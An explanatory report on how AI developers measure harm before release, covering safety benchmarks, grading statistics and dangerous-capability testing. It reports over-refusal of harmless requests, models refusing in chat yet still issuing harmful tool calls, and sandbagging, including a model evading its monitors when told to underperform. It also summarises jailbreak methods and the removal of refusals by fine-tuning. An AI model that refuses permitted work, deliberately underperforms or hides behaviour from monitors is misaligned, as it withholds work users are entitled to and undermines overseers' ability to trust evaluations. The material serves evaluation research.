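# Developers' responsibility to measure harm before releasing an AI model

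## Who builds, who deploys and what counts as harm

Before releasing a new AI model to the public, a company usually tests it for harm. Testers check how the model responds to dangerous requests and what it could help a determined person do. The company that trained the model mostly decides which tests to run, how hard to push the model, and what result would delay the release. A second company then often builds a product on the model and adds its own protections. The product that people actually use is therefore untested unless someone runs new tests on it.

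In this report, a developer is a company that trains a model and first makes it available. A deployer puts a product built on a model in front of users. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind its own chatbot, including the homework-friendly version that Ortutay (2026) describes in *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*. The industry uses these terms inconsistently. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* uses "developers" for the customers who build on OpenAI's models. Anthropic calls such customers "operators", as Askell and Carlsmith do in *Claude’s Constitution*. Statutes have their own definitions.

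A hypothetical company of eight people sells a homework helper for thirteen- to seventeen-year-olds. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company pays to use a large developer's model and buys a filter from a third company.

### From training run to homework helper

The developer starts by collecting text and images, much of it from the internet, and removes some unwanted material, such as duplicates, private data and passages with dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (its "weights") until the model can reproduce patterns from billions or trillions of examples. In post-training, the developer refines the model with further examples and with rewards for the answers that people prefer, and the model usually learns to refuse some requests. The *International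 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and adds another that is important here, system integration, in which a company joins the model to other software. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing.

A safeguard is any measure that makes harm less likely, including training a model to refuse harmful requests and cleaning its training data. A guardrail is a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter on requests and answers or a fixed set of instructions. A developer can test a model with or without its guardrails, and the results can be quite different.

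Next the developer releases the model. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can access to models released with their data and code and without restrictions. Four forms of release are enough to understand the homework company's options.

| Form of release | What the homework company could do | What the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own product | Nothing; students would use the developer's app | Control of instructions, filters and accounts |
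| Paid interface (API) | Send requests from its own software, write instructions, add filters | The weights, a view of usage, the power to cut a customer off |
| Fine-tuning service | All of that, and train the model further on, say, marked essays | The same powers, over a model that may no longer behave as it did in testing |
| Open weights | Download the model, run it on its own machines and alter it | No means of recalling copies or forcing an update |

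*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) points out that a developer can watch for risky activity and limit how many requests a customer sends when access is through an interface, while downloadable models are hard to track. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, run the model and alter it, including when it refuses requests. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that a developer who has released weights effectively cannot shut down what others build with them. Fine-tuning also blurs the line between developer and deployer. The US telecommunications agency NTIA, in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), treats a deployer that fine-tunes a model as a downstream developer, since the extra training can reduce or increase the model's dangers.

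The homework company picks the paid interface. It writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that its software sends with every student's message. In the prompt, the company tells the model to act as a patient tutor, explain the method and not write the essay. Then it installs the filter.

OpenAI publishes a filter of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, the customer writes a policy, and the filter uses it to classify a user's message or the main model's answer, returning its reasoning with the classification. The customer's software controls what happens next, such as blocking the answer or passing the conversation to a person. Because the policy is sent with each request, the customer can change it without retraining the filter. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences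 for teens* introduced ready-made policies on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Suicide has no separate category, so a homework company that used only these six policies could easily leave a gap. OpenAI calls the set a starting point for companies to extend.

Developers also attach conditions. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* bars anyone under 18 from the company's own consumer service but lets other companies build products for minors, including tutoring products, if they add safety features such as age verification, filtering and monitoring. Anthropic periodically audits customers and can close an account. It may also supply a child-safety prompt, but cautions that such measures are not infallible. OpenAI sets similar terms and advises companies to use its newest flagship models,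 which have its latest protections. Because teenagers are supposed to use Anthropic's models only through other companies' products, Anthropic has no teenage users of its own to learn from.

Both developers justify the arrangement in the same way. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* says the deployer is best placed to handle the risks specific to its product because it controls the product's design and knows its users. The eight-person company does know that its users are fifteen-year-olds studying chemistry, but it knows only what the developer publishes about its testing, and it cannot retrain the model. Brown's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) warned that some small firms selling directly to customers would lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers the model's intended uses, and deployers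 to report its actual effects back to developers.

A research centre run by the London School of Economics (LSE) and the children's charity 5Rights Foundation audited five AI tools widely used in education, including MagicSchool AI and Microsoft Copilot. It found dangerous misinformation about self-harm, false facts presented as lessons, and leaks of children's data to commercial trackers from adult websites. The leaks were a failure of the product that testing a model's answers would not detect.

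### Four meanings of "harmful"

Someone who asks how harmful the homework helper is could mean any of four things, and the helper could get a good result on one and a terrible result on another.

The most familiar kind of harm is a harmful answer, such as a crash diet for a girl who has mentioned that she stopped eating. Testers usually measure this with a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers as harmful or acceptable. The violation rate is the share of prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer. Careful testers also count over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a homework helper that won't discuss the Holocaust or human reproduction can have a low violation rate and still be useless for history and biology. In red-teaming, people or programs search for harmful behaviour and change their approach as they go, so they can find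 failures that a fixed list misses, but the results are harder to compare between models.

For a report published in August 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, posed as three 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse. They prepared 20 prompts for each character. Vilcarino (2025), in *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis. AI Gave Them Harmful Advice*, reported that ChatGPT gave harmful advice about half the time. When a researcher asked for a rawer and more graphic follow-up post, ChatGPT complied by writing a poem, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The study measured harmful answers to prompts that adults had written, and no teenagers took part, so it doesn't estimate how often real 13-year-olds receive such advice.

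A dangerous capability is a model's ability, without safeguards, to help someone cause rare and very large harms, such as those from biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that does not refuse requests, and try to draw out its full ability with tools or extra computing time, a process called elicitation. Evaluations are called pre-mitigation when testers run them without safeguards and post-mitigation when they run them with safeguards. In an uplift trial, experimenters compare how well people do a task with the model and how well others do it without the model, perhaps with only a search engine.

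A model can refuse every weapons question on a benchmark, for a violation rate of zero, and still contain knowledge that anyone can use if they get past the refusals or strip them from an open-weight copy. The opposite case matters more to the homework company, because a model much too weak to help with a weapon can still tell a teenager how to hide an eating disorder, which takes no rare knowledge. So the homework company learns almost nothing about its own main risk when the developer announces that its model falls below the threshold for dangerous capability.

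Harmful conduct arises when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act by issuing tool calls, which are structured instructions that other software carries out. Suppose the homework helper can now search the web and email teachers. A student asks it to send a teacher a threatening message, and the model writes that it cannot help with that. This reply does not establish whether the model also issued a tool call that sent the email.

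*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared written refusals with tool calls in five models, using 2,304 prompts. Models refused unsafe requests in text but made the tool call anyway, in some cases for as many as 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. A model's refusal rate in chat was therefore a poor predictor of its safety with tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found the same gap in open-weight models and tested whether training on written refusals would close it. In a pilot that ran each training only once, the refusals carried over to tool calls for three combinations of model and training recipe. However, the same recipe made Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stop making tool calls even on harmless requests. A deployer who adds tools to a model that looked safe in conversation therefore needs to run new tests.

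Harm that has occurred is something that happened to somebody, such as an injury, a death or a theft. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had guided their 16-year-old son Adam toward his death by suicide that April. According to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, OpenAI called the death tragic and denied responsibility for it. A violation rate could not settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what caused one death.

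Bengio and colleagues define a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A violation rate is some evidence of hazard, but estimating risk also requires data that can only come from real use. If students send the homework helper a million messages a month and one in 2,000 touches on self-harm, that makes 500 messages. A 2% violation rate would then mean ten harmful answers a month, and a 10% rate would mean fifty. These estimates assume that the test prompts resemble what students write, and they may not. No test of the model's answers can show how many students would act on the harmful ones, or how many would have found the same information on a website.

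### History: from model cards to safety frameworks

The practice of publishing test results alongside a model grew out of failures that were discovered too late. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women, among other groups. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that such errors surfaced only after the models were in use and the people affected complained. They proposed the model card, a one- or two-page record of the model's maker, its intended and unsuitable uses, the test data, and the results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Their two sample cards covered a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector, which each did one job and so needed only a few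 lines to describe their intended use.

General-purpose models have no such short list of uses, so the documents grew longer. Developers now commonly publish a system card, which reports a model's tests and safeguards at release, although some still call it a model card, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro in 2025. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic has undertaken to be open in its system cards about where its model's behaviour departs from the company's intentions. Since 2023 several developers have also published safety frameworks, policies that link levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Under these frameworks, unlike the 2018 model card, a test result is supposed to change what the company does. Many of the commitments take an if-then form. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make a biological weapon, the company adds stronger security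 and monitoring. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish such frameworks, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### Three questions

What should a developer measure before release, given that a model's answers, its capabilities, its conduct and the injury it actually causes can easily diverge? Who is responsible if a fifteen-year-old gets a harmful answer from a product that a developer, a homework company and a filter vendor built together? As of December 2026, how do companies' practices compare with legal requirements, standards and researchers' recommendations?

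## How a benchmark turns answers into a harm rate

When a developer reports that its model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of test prompts, the figure depends on the model and on five decisions by the testers: which harms to look for, which prompts to write, how many answers to collect, how to grade them and how to combine the grades. These decisions differ greatly between two public benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a general test for chatbots from MLCommons, a nonprofit with academic and corporate members. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test based on regulations and companies' own rules.

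| | AILuminate v1.0 | AIR-Bench 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of the categories | A working group, mostly researchers and engineers | 8 government frameworks and 16 company policies |
| Harm categories | 12 | 314, under 45 broader headings |
| Prompts | 12,000 hidden and 12,000 for practice | 5,694, all public |
| Prompts per category | 1,000 in each set | About 18 |
| Grader | Several models whose identity is secret | GPT-4o, with separate instructions for each category |
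| Main result | Share of harmful answers, turned into one of five grades | Share of requests refused |

### Choosing harms and writing prompts

AILuminate's categories are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, privacy, sexual content, and specialised advice on health, law, money or elections. Testers can leave out sexual content and specialised advice because they are harmful only in some settings. Sexual content might suit a fiction service for adults, for example, but not a product for children.

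Whether an answer counts as a violation depends a good deal on how the benchmark defines each category. Disordered eating comes under self-harm, so an answer that encourages a girl to keep starving herself is a violation. But health advice passes if the answer includes a disclaimer, and the grading rules prohibit checking whether the advice is true. A homework helper could tell a student the wrong dose of a painkiller, add that a doctor should confirm it, and pass in that category.

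The organisers hired three suppliers to write prompts in the voices of two kinds of user. One asks outright for something harmful, and the other adds a simple cover story, such as claiming to be an AI-safety researcher. Neither user is an expert who keeps rewriting a request until it works. The testing company PRISM Eval tried that approach in a side study. It used software to improve the prompts, and the prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that several leading models earned Good or Very Good on AILuminate, but every model did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around its refusals. An AILuminate score is therefore evidence of how a model handles casual misuse, but provides little evidence of how it would handle a determined attacker.

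Language models drafted prompts for each AIR-Bench category and people revised them, producing 1,873 base prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote these in uncommon dialects, or added a claim that experts approved of the request. Some prompts give a fictional bank customer's income and credit score and tell the model to decide on a loan. Zeng and colleagues tested 22 models, and most made the decision without warning against using it for a real customer. None of the three earlier benchmarks they examined covered automated decisions of this kind, which regulators in the EU, the US and China all mention.

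Both prompt sets are still in use. MLCommons lists version 1.0 as its current safety test, with public results in English and French. It has also added a draft jailbreak test (version 0.5) that measures how much a model's score falls under attack. LLM Stats' *AIR-Bench* page, which collects published scores, lists 0.880 for Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 on the 2024 prompts.

### Collecting and grading the answers

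The tester sends each prompt to the model and stores the answer. Because people cannot read 12,000 answers for every new model, another language model usually grades them.

AIR-Bench's grader gives 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an answer that neither refuses nor really engages, and 0 for help with the harmful task, even if the model adds an ethical warning. The main result, the refusal rate, counts only the 1s. The highest refusal rate in 2024 was 89%, but some of the other 11% of answers may have scored 0.5, so the share that gave harmful help may be lower than 11%. Zeng and colleagues compared the grader with human judges and found a kappa of 0.86, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

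AILuminate combines the verdicts of several grader models, so that no single developer's grader can bias the result towards related models. The organisers trained some of the graders on answers that three people had labelled by majority vote. They keep the choice of graders and the rule for combining verdicts secret, because a developer with access to the grading system could use it to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score even if some of the remaining answers were unsafe.

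Human graders make mistakes too. The organisers asked psychiatrists at Stanford to review answers about suicide, since an ordinary rater may miss danger signs that a clinician would notice. A model can also seem safe only because it misunderstood the request, as some open models did in a pilot with images. A more capable successor might understand the request and comply.

Two results reported under the same benchmark name may not be comparable. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original HarmBench test applies 16 attack methods to each harmful request and uses its own grader, while a Stanford leaderboard sends the same requests unaltered and uses a different grader. If a developer reports "HarmBench: 2%" without saying which procedure it followed, readers can't tell which other results the figure can be compared with.

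### From a percentage to a grade

AILuminate divides the number of violating answers by the total, then compares the result with a reference score. The organisers set the reference at the worse score of the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

Suppose the reference score is 2%. A model with a violation rate of 1% or less is then Very Good, one between 1% and 3% is Good, one from 3% to just under 6% is Fair, and one at 6% or more is Poor. Excellent is the only grade with a fixed limit, at 0.1%. If small open models improve and the reference falls to 1%, a model that still scores 1.8% drops from Good to Fair without having changed. A buyer can use the grades to compare a model with others on the market, but not to judge whether its rate of harm is acceptable for fifteen-year-olds. China instead sets fixed numerical pass marks.

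Under AILuminate's rules, a deployer that adds a new system prompt to a tested model must present the resulting system as untested. The homework company has told its model to act as a patient tutor, so it cannot advertise the developer's grade as its own.

### How much a small count can show

Suppose testers find six violations in 1,200 prompts, or 0.5%. Another 1,200 prompts of the same kind might have produced three violations or ten. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, and the method behind it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. For small percentages the Wilson interval works well:

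(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.005), n is the number of prompts (1,200) and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.23% to 1.09%, so the true rate could be less than half the reported one or more than double it. A rival model with twelve violations in 1,200 prompts would have an interval of about 0.57% to 1.74%. Its observed rate is twice as high, but the two intervals overlap widely, and a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

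A model that produces no violations on a benchmark can still have a violation rate above zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no violations in n prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No violations in 1,000 prompts is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.3%. If the model receives 10 million requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, it receives 10,000 harmful requests, and a 0.3% rate would mean about 30 harmful answers a day.

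These intervals are much wider within a single category. With only 18 prompts, a model that refuses every one could still fail on as many as 15% of similar requests. AIR-Bench's 314 categories can reveal an overlooked kind of harm, but they cannot show that a model is reliable in any one category. AILuminate's 1,000 prompts per category give narrower intervals. Still, a model with one violation in 1,000 earns an Excellent for that category, although the interval runs up to about 0.56%, more than five times the limit for the grade.

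The calculation assumes that each prompt is independent evidence. But AIR-Bench's rewritten prompts are close copies of its base prompts, and a model that refuses the original will often refuse the version in dialect. If every copy got the same result as its base prompt, the 5,694 prompts would provide little more evidence than the 1,873 base prompts, and the correct interval would be about 1.7 times as wide.

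The most important assumption is that test prompts resemble real ones. If they don't, adding more of them won't fix the estimate. Contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts to fit its hazard categories, and each test is one message and one answer. But a student might mention skipping lunch in the middle of a biology question, then bring it up again twenty messages later. The figure of 30 harmful answers a day depends on the model giving such students harmful answers at the same rate as it did for the contractors' prompts. It also depends on the guess that one request in 1,000 is harmful, and on the grader making no mistakes.

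### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable answers that it flags by mistake. If a tester knows both, the true violation rate is:

(share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose the grader flags 2% of answers, catches 90% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable ones. The true harm rate is (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. In a set of 1,000 answers, about 11 are harmful. The grader catches about ten of them and wrongly flags another ten, so about half of the answers it flags are acceptable.

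When harm is rare, the result depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that were 0.5% instead of 1%, the same 2% of flags would imply a true rate of 1.7%, and at 1.5% it would imply only 0.6%. To measure a rate this small, people must check many ordinary answers as well as the flagged ones. The grader's error rates may also differ between models, for example because one model writes long, hedged answers that confuse it. (Filters on a finished product make both kinds of error as well.)

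Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's grader to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that this does limited damage to the grades because the reference models are scored with the same bias. That is only partly convincing, since false alarms make good and bad models look more alike. With the error rates above, a model with a true violation rate of 0.2% would score about 1.2%, and a reference model with a true rate of 1% would score 1.9%. The first model's true rate is a fifth of the reference's, which would earn Very Good, but its measured rate is 0.62 of the reference's, which earns only Good. If the grader has a 1% false-positive rate, even a model that never gave a harmful answer could not earn Excellent.

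### One answer or many

Most benchmarks report how often a single answer is acceptable, but a model's answers vary, and a student who dislikes one can ask for another. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times.

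The consistency score is the chance that four answers drawn at random from a model's six answers to a prompt are all correct. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try score of 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. The strictest measure multiplies the consistency scores for the four prompts in a family, which in effect requires a model to be right 16 times out of 16.

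The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single tries, 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8%, but was 29.4 points behind on consistency. Roughly half of the lost consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and the rest from prompts it got wrong only sometimes.

The tasks have nothing to do with safety, and the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had already failed, so the percentages do not apply to harmful requests, though the arithmetic does. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attack gets past a model's refusals, which was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon on requests about chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repeating the same prompt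 would probably succeed less often, because some prompts nearly always fail and others nearly always work. An attacker who varies the prompt avoids this limitation. A developer that expects persistent users should therefore report both the average and the share of prompts that produced harm in at least one of, say, ten answers.

### Refusing harmless requests

To measure over-refusal, testers add harmless requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous, as "How do I kill a frozen computer program?" would, with similar requests that are unsafe. The lab lists XSTest as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the leading models well. HarmBench is also saturated.

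Benchmarks combine refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in several ways, and the choice can change which model ranks first. appliedscientific, which publishes a refusal leaderboard, subtracts the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses both at the same rate scores 0. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that averages how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusal.

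Suppose one model refuses 98% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, while a second refuses 88% and 4%. Subtracting the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for harmful ones gives scores of 0.78 and 0.84, so the second model ranks higher. Averaging the share of harmful requests refused with the share of harmless requests answered, and giving the former three times the weight, produces 0.935 and 0.90, so the first model ranks higher. The first model may well be the better choice for weapons questions, but the second would make a more useful tutor, so a company choosing a model for homework help needs to see both rates before anyone combines them.

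The two index publishers also test different things under the same heading. Artificial Analysis runs closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, so its ranking may compare one company's model and filters with another company's model alone. Artificial Analysis also starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out harms where the right answer is a matter of judgement or depends heavily on context, which include much of what could go wrong between a tutor and a teenager.

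Over-refusal occurs even on trivial tasks. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of attempts, and only Anthropic's models refused any. The researchers counted these refusals as failures because nothing in the tasks was dangerous.

### When the test prompts leak

A benchmark is less useful if the model was trained on its prompts. A published test can end up in the internet text that developers collect for training, and a developer could also train on the test deliberately. Suppose half the prompts were in the training data, the model refuses all of those, and it gives harmful answers to 4% of the rest. Its measured harm rate will be 2%, half its rate on new prompts.

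Zeng and colleagues published all of AIR-Bench's prompts, answers and grades, so anyone can check their work or train a model on it. Gray Swan keeps its prompts private, which guards against such training, but outsiders have to trust the test without being able to check it. Kelly and colleagues compromised by releasing 112 prompts and keeping 432 private.

AILuminate's organisers also keep their official set hidden and hold spare prompts to replace any that seem to have leaked. But they drew the hidden and practice sets at random from the same pool, so training on the practice prompts could raise a model's official score without making it much safer in general. Ghosh and colleagues describe a tenth of the practice set as public and the rest as available on request, while MLCommons now calls all 12,000 practice prompts public. Testers who reach a model through its developer's paid interface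 also send the hidden prompts through that developer's computers. The organisers rely partly on rules to address these weaknesses. They discourage methods that raise scores without a matching gain in safety, and can permanently ban a developer for breaking their policies.

### What 210 benchmarks measure

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most share the weaknesses of these two. They searched major AI conferences and preprints by keyword and stopped when additional benchmarks revealed no new patterns. They also counted tests of bias, privacy and fairness as safety tests, so their percentages describe a broad field and may not hold for the tests that leading developers use.

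Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a standard list of harmful requests. Another 33 searched for new forms of a familiar risk, and just two were designed so that they could reveal entirely unexpected behaviour. On most of these benchmarks, a good result therefore shows that a model avoids mistakes that somebody had already thought of. Like AILuminate, 143 of the 210 tested models on isolated single exchanges.

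Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass or fail. Under that rule, an insult and a detailed suicide plan each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those had a stated, principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others relied on the designers' judgement or on labels from a language model, or had no stated reason. Nearly all the benchmarks (198) came with some acknowledgement of uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer.

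A developer may learn less than it hopes from running more benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three underlying traits explained most of the differences between models' scores: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A system card with eight good scores may therefore contain only about three separate findings. For several benchmarks, around ten well-chosen prompts were enough to estimate a model's full score, which would make testing far cheaper. But ten prompts cannot rule out a rare failure. A model that passes all ten could still have a violation rate of 26% on similar requests.

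### From failure rate to expected harm

Yu and colleagues propose estimating harm by multiplying three quantities. The first is the benchmark failure rate, the only one of the three that a benchmark supplies. The second is prevalence, which covers how often the dangerous situation arises in real use and how often a failure then leads to a loss. The third is severity, the size of each loss.

The first example adds only prevalence, combining refusal rates from AIR-Bench with data from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with chatbots. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, refused 50% of test requests for sexual content and 49% of those involving violence or extremism, so the two problems look about equally serious on the benchmark. In WildChat, however, 5.93% of exchanges concerned sexual content and 0.79% concerned violence or extremism. Multiplying each share by the rate at which GPT-4o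 failed to refuse gives about 30,000 unrefused requests per million for sexual content and about 4,000 for violence or extremism.

For self-harm, the result is only 95 per million, because such requests made up one exchange in 2,000 and GPT-4o refused 81% of them. The reason for including severity is that a ranking by frequency alone would put self-harm last, which few people would accept. The estimate assumes users like WildChat's, but a product for teenagers may attract far more messages about self-harm than a general chatbot does.

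The second example estimates what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform in a year. Yu and colleagues round each quantity to the nearest power or half-power of ten because they want only the rough size of the answer.

| Quantity | Evidence | Rounded value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate | GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright prompts under known jailbreaks | 10⁻² |
| Share of jailbreak attempts | 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat exchanges | 10⁻² |
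| Share of violations that reach court | 3,944 US lawsuits a year against about 2 million takedown notices | 10⁻³ |
| Requests a year | 1,000 daily users making 10 requests each | 10⁶·⁵ |
| Cost of each case | A typical US award of $31,591 | 10⁴·⁵ |

We multiply powers of ten by adding their exponents: −2 − 2 − 3 + 6.5 + 4.5 = 4. The expected cost is therefore about 10⁴ dollars, or $10,000, a year. The unrounded figures give about $13,000, so the rounding made little difference.

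The choice of award matters much more. The figure of $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is close to the median award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few enormous awards pull far higher. Yu and colleagues put the upper end of their range at $2.9 million. If awards follow the bell curve on a logarithmic scale that this range suggests, the ordinary average is about $400,000 and the expected cost rises to roughly $170,000 a year. They say that they wanted a typical case and that the numbers are only illustrative, but a company that copied the method to set its insurance or safety budget could underestimate its expected cost by a factor of 13.

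A deeper problem is that the calculation measures the platform's loss rather than the victim's. It counts a violation only if somebody sues, so it divides the harm by about 500 before pricing it. That is reasonable for estimating a platform's legal bills, but an author whose book a chatbot has copied is harmed whether or not anyone sues, and so is a family that never learns what a homework helper told their child. A developer that used this formula to decide how much testing to do would spend least on the harms that victims are least likely to take to court.

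## Testing what a model can do without safeguards

All of those rates describe a model that still has its refusals. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic offers Mythos, which has looser safeguards, to organisations it has approved for work in those fields. A low violation rate for Fable would therefore be weak evidence of what the underlying model can do.

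*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways people can get past safeguards. A user can write a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to defeat refusals, or use a fine-tuning service to train the refusals away. A thief or a disloyal employee can copy the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and removing its refusals reduces its ability only a little. Bowen and colleagues examined Llama 3 models that had been further trained to be helpful-only. These models refused far less and kept their accuracy on a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge.

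### From threat scenario to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat scenario, which sets out who the attacker is, what they already know, and which step the model might make easier. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on an earlier Mythos model, describes Anthropic's two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, a model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known weapons. In CB-2, a well-resourced team wants a new weapon, and the model replaces or meaningfully speeds up expert researchers. A test with novices can inform a decision about CB-1 but reveals very little about CB-2.

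The developer then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it has promised stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal. Testers use much of their judgement in turning these conditions into tasks and scores, because no benchmark score corresponds to "many well-protected systems".

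Next, the developer prepares a helpful-only model, a version that doesn't refuse requests, because refusals and ignorance can produce the same score. A model that refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers the rest correctly gets 60%, and so does a model that tries all 100 and knows 60 of the answers. Developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same process, so they may have no earlier version without refusals and have to make one, even though it is dangerous if it leaks.

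"Without safeguards" can also mean different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of refusals with the outer filters switched off and the trained refusals still in place. This is a sensible way to test refusals, but it would underestimate what the model knows.

The next step is elicitation, in which testers give the model tools and more computing time, try different instructions, allow repeated attempts and may train it on the type of task. Then they compare the result with a baseline, usually the performance of human experts or of novices who have only the internet. A score of 60% on virology questions means little without knowing whether specialists get, say, 25% or 90%.

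Finally, the developer decides whether the model has reached the threshold and so needs the stronger safeguards.

### Why failure is weak evidence

Completing a dangerous task shows that a model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts. A tester who allows ten attempts will see ten failures about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and may conclude that the model can't do it. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts help an attacker most when success is obvious, as when a program gains access to a computer, but a novice who receives 100 laboratory plans, five of them sound, may not know which five to use.

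Outside testers are particularly likely to miss an ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the filters on a public product can hide the model's real limits, and that caps on the number of requests may leave testers with too few results. They recommend helpful-only models with filters disabled, and in some cases access to the model's internal workings. Reading the model's written reasoning can also help testers tell a refusal from a real inability. Time is another constraint. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. (The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers.)

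A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and evade its monitors, it was able to do so undetected. A low score combined with a clean monitoring record is therefore weaker evidence than it was for models that could not hide what they were doing. OpenAI's test doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

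Bowen and colleagues therefore treat every result as a lower bound on ability and recommend a safety margin. Suppose a developer thinks a model would be dangerous if it scored 60% on a certain test, and better tools and prompts have raised earlier models' scores by up to 15 points in the months after release. The developer should then add safeguards once a model scores 45%. A margin has a drawback, since filters that block weapons questions also block some legitimate biology questions.

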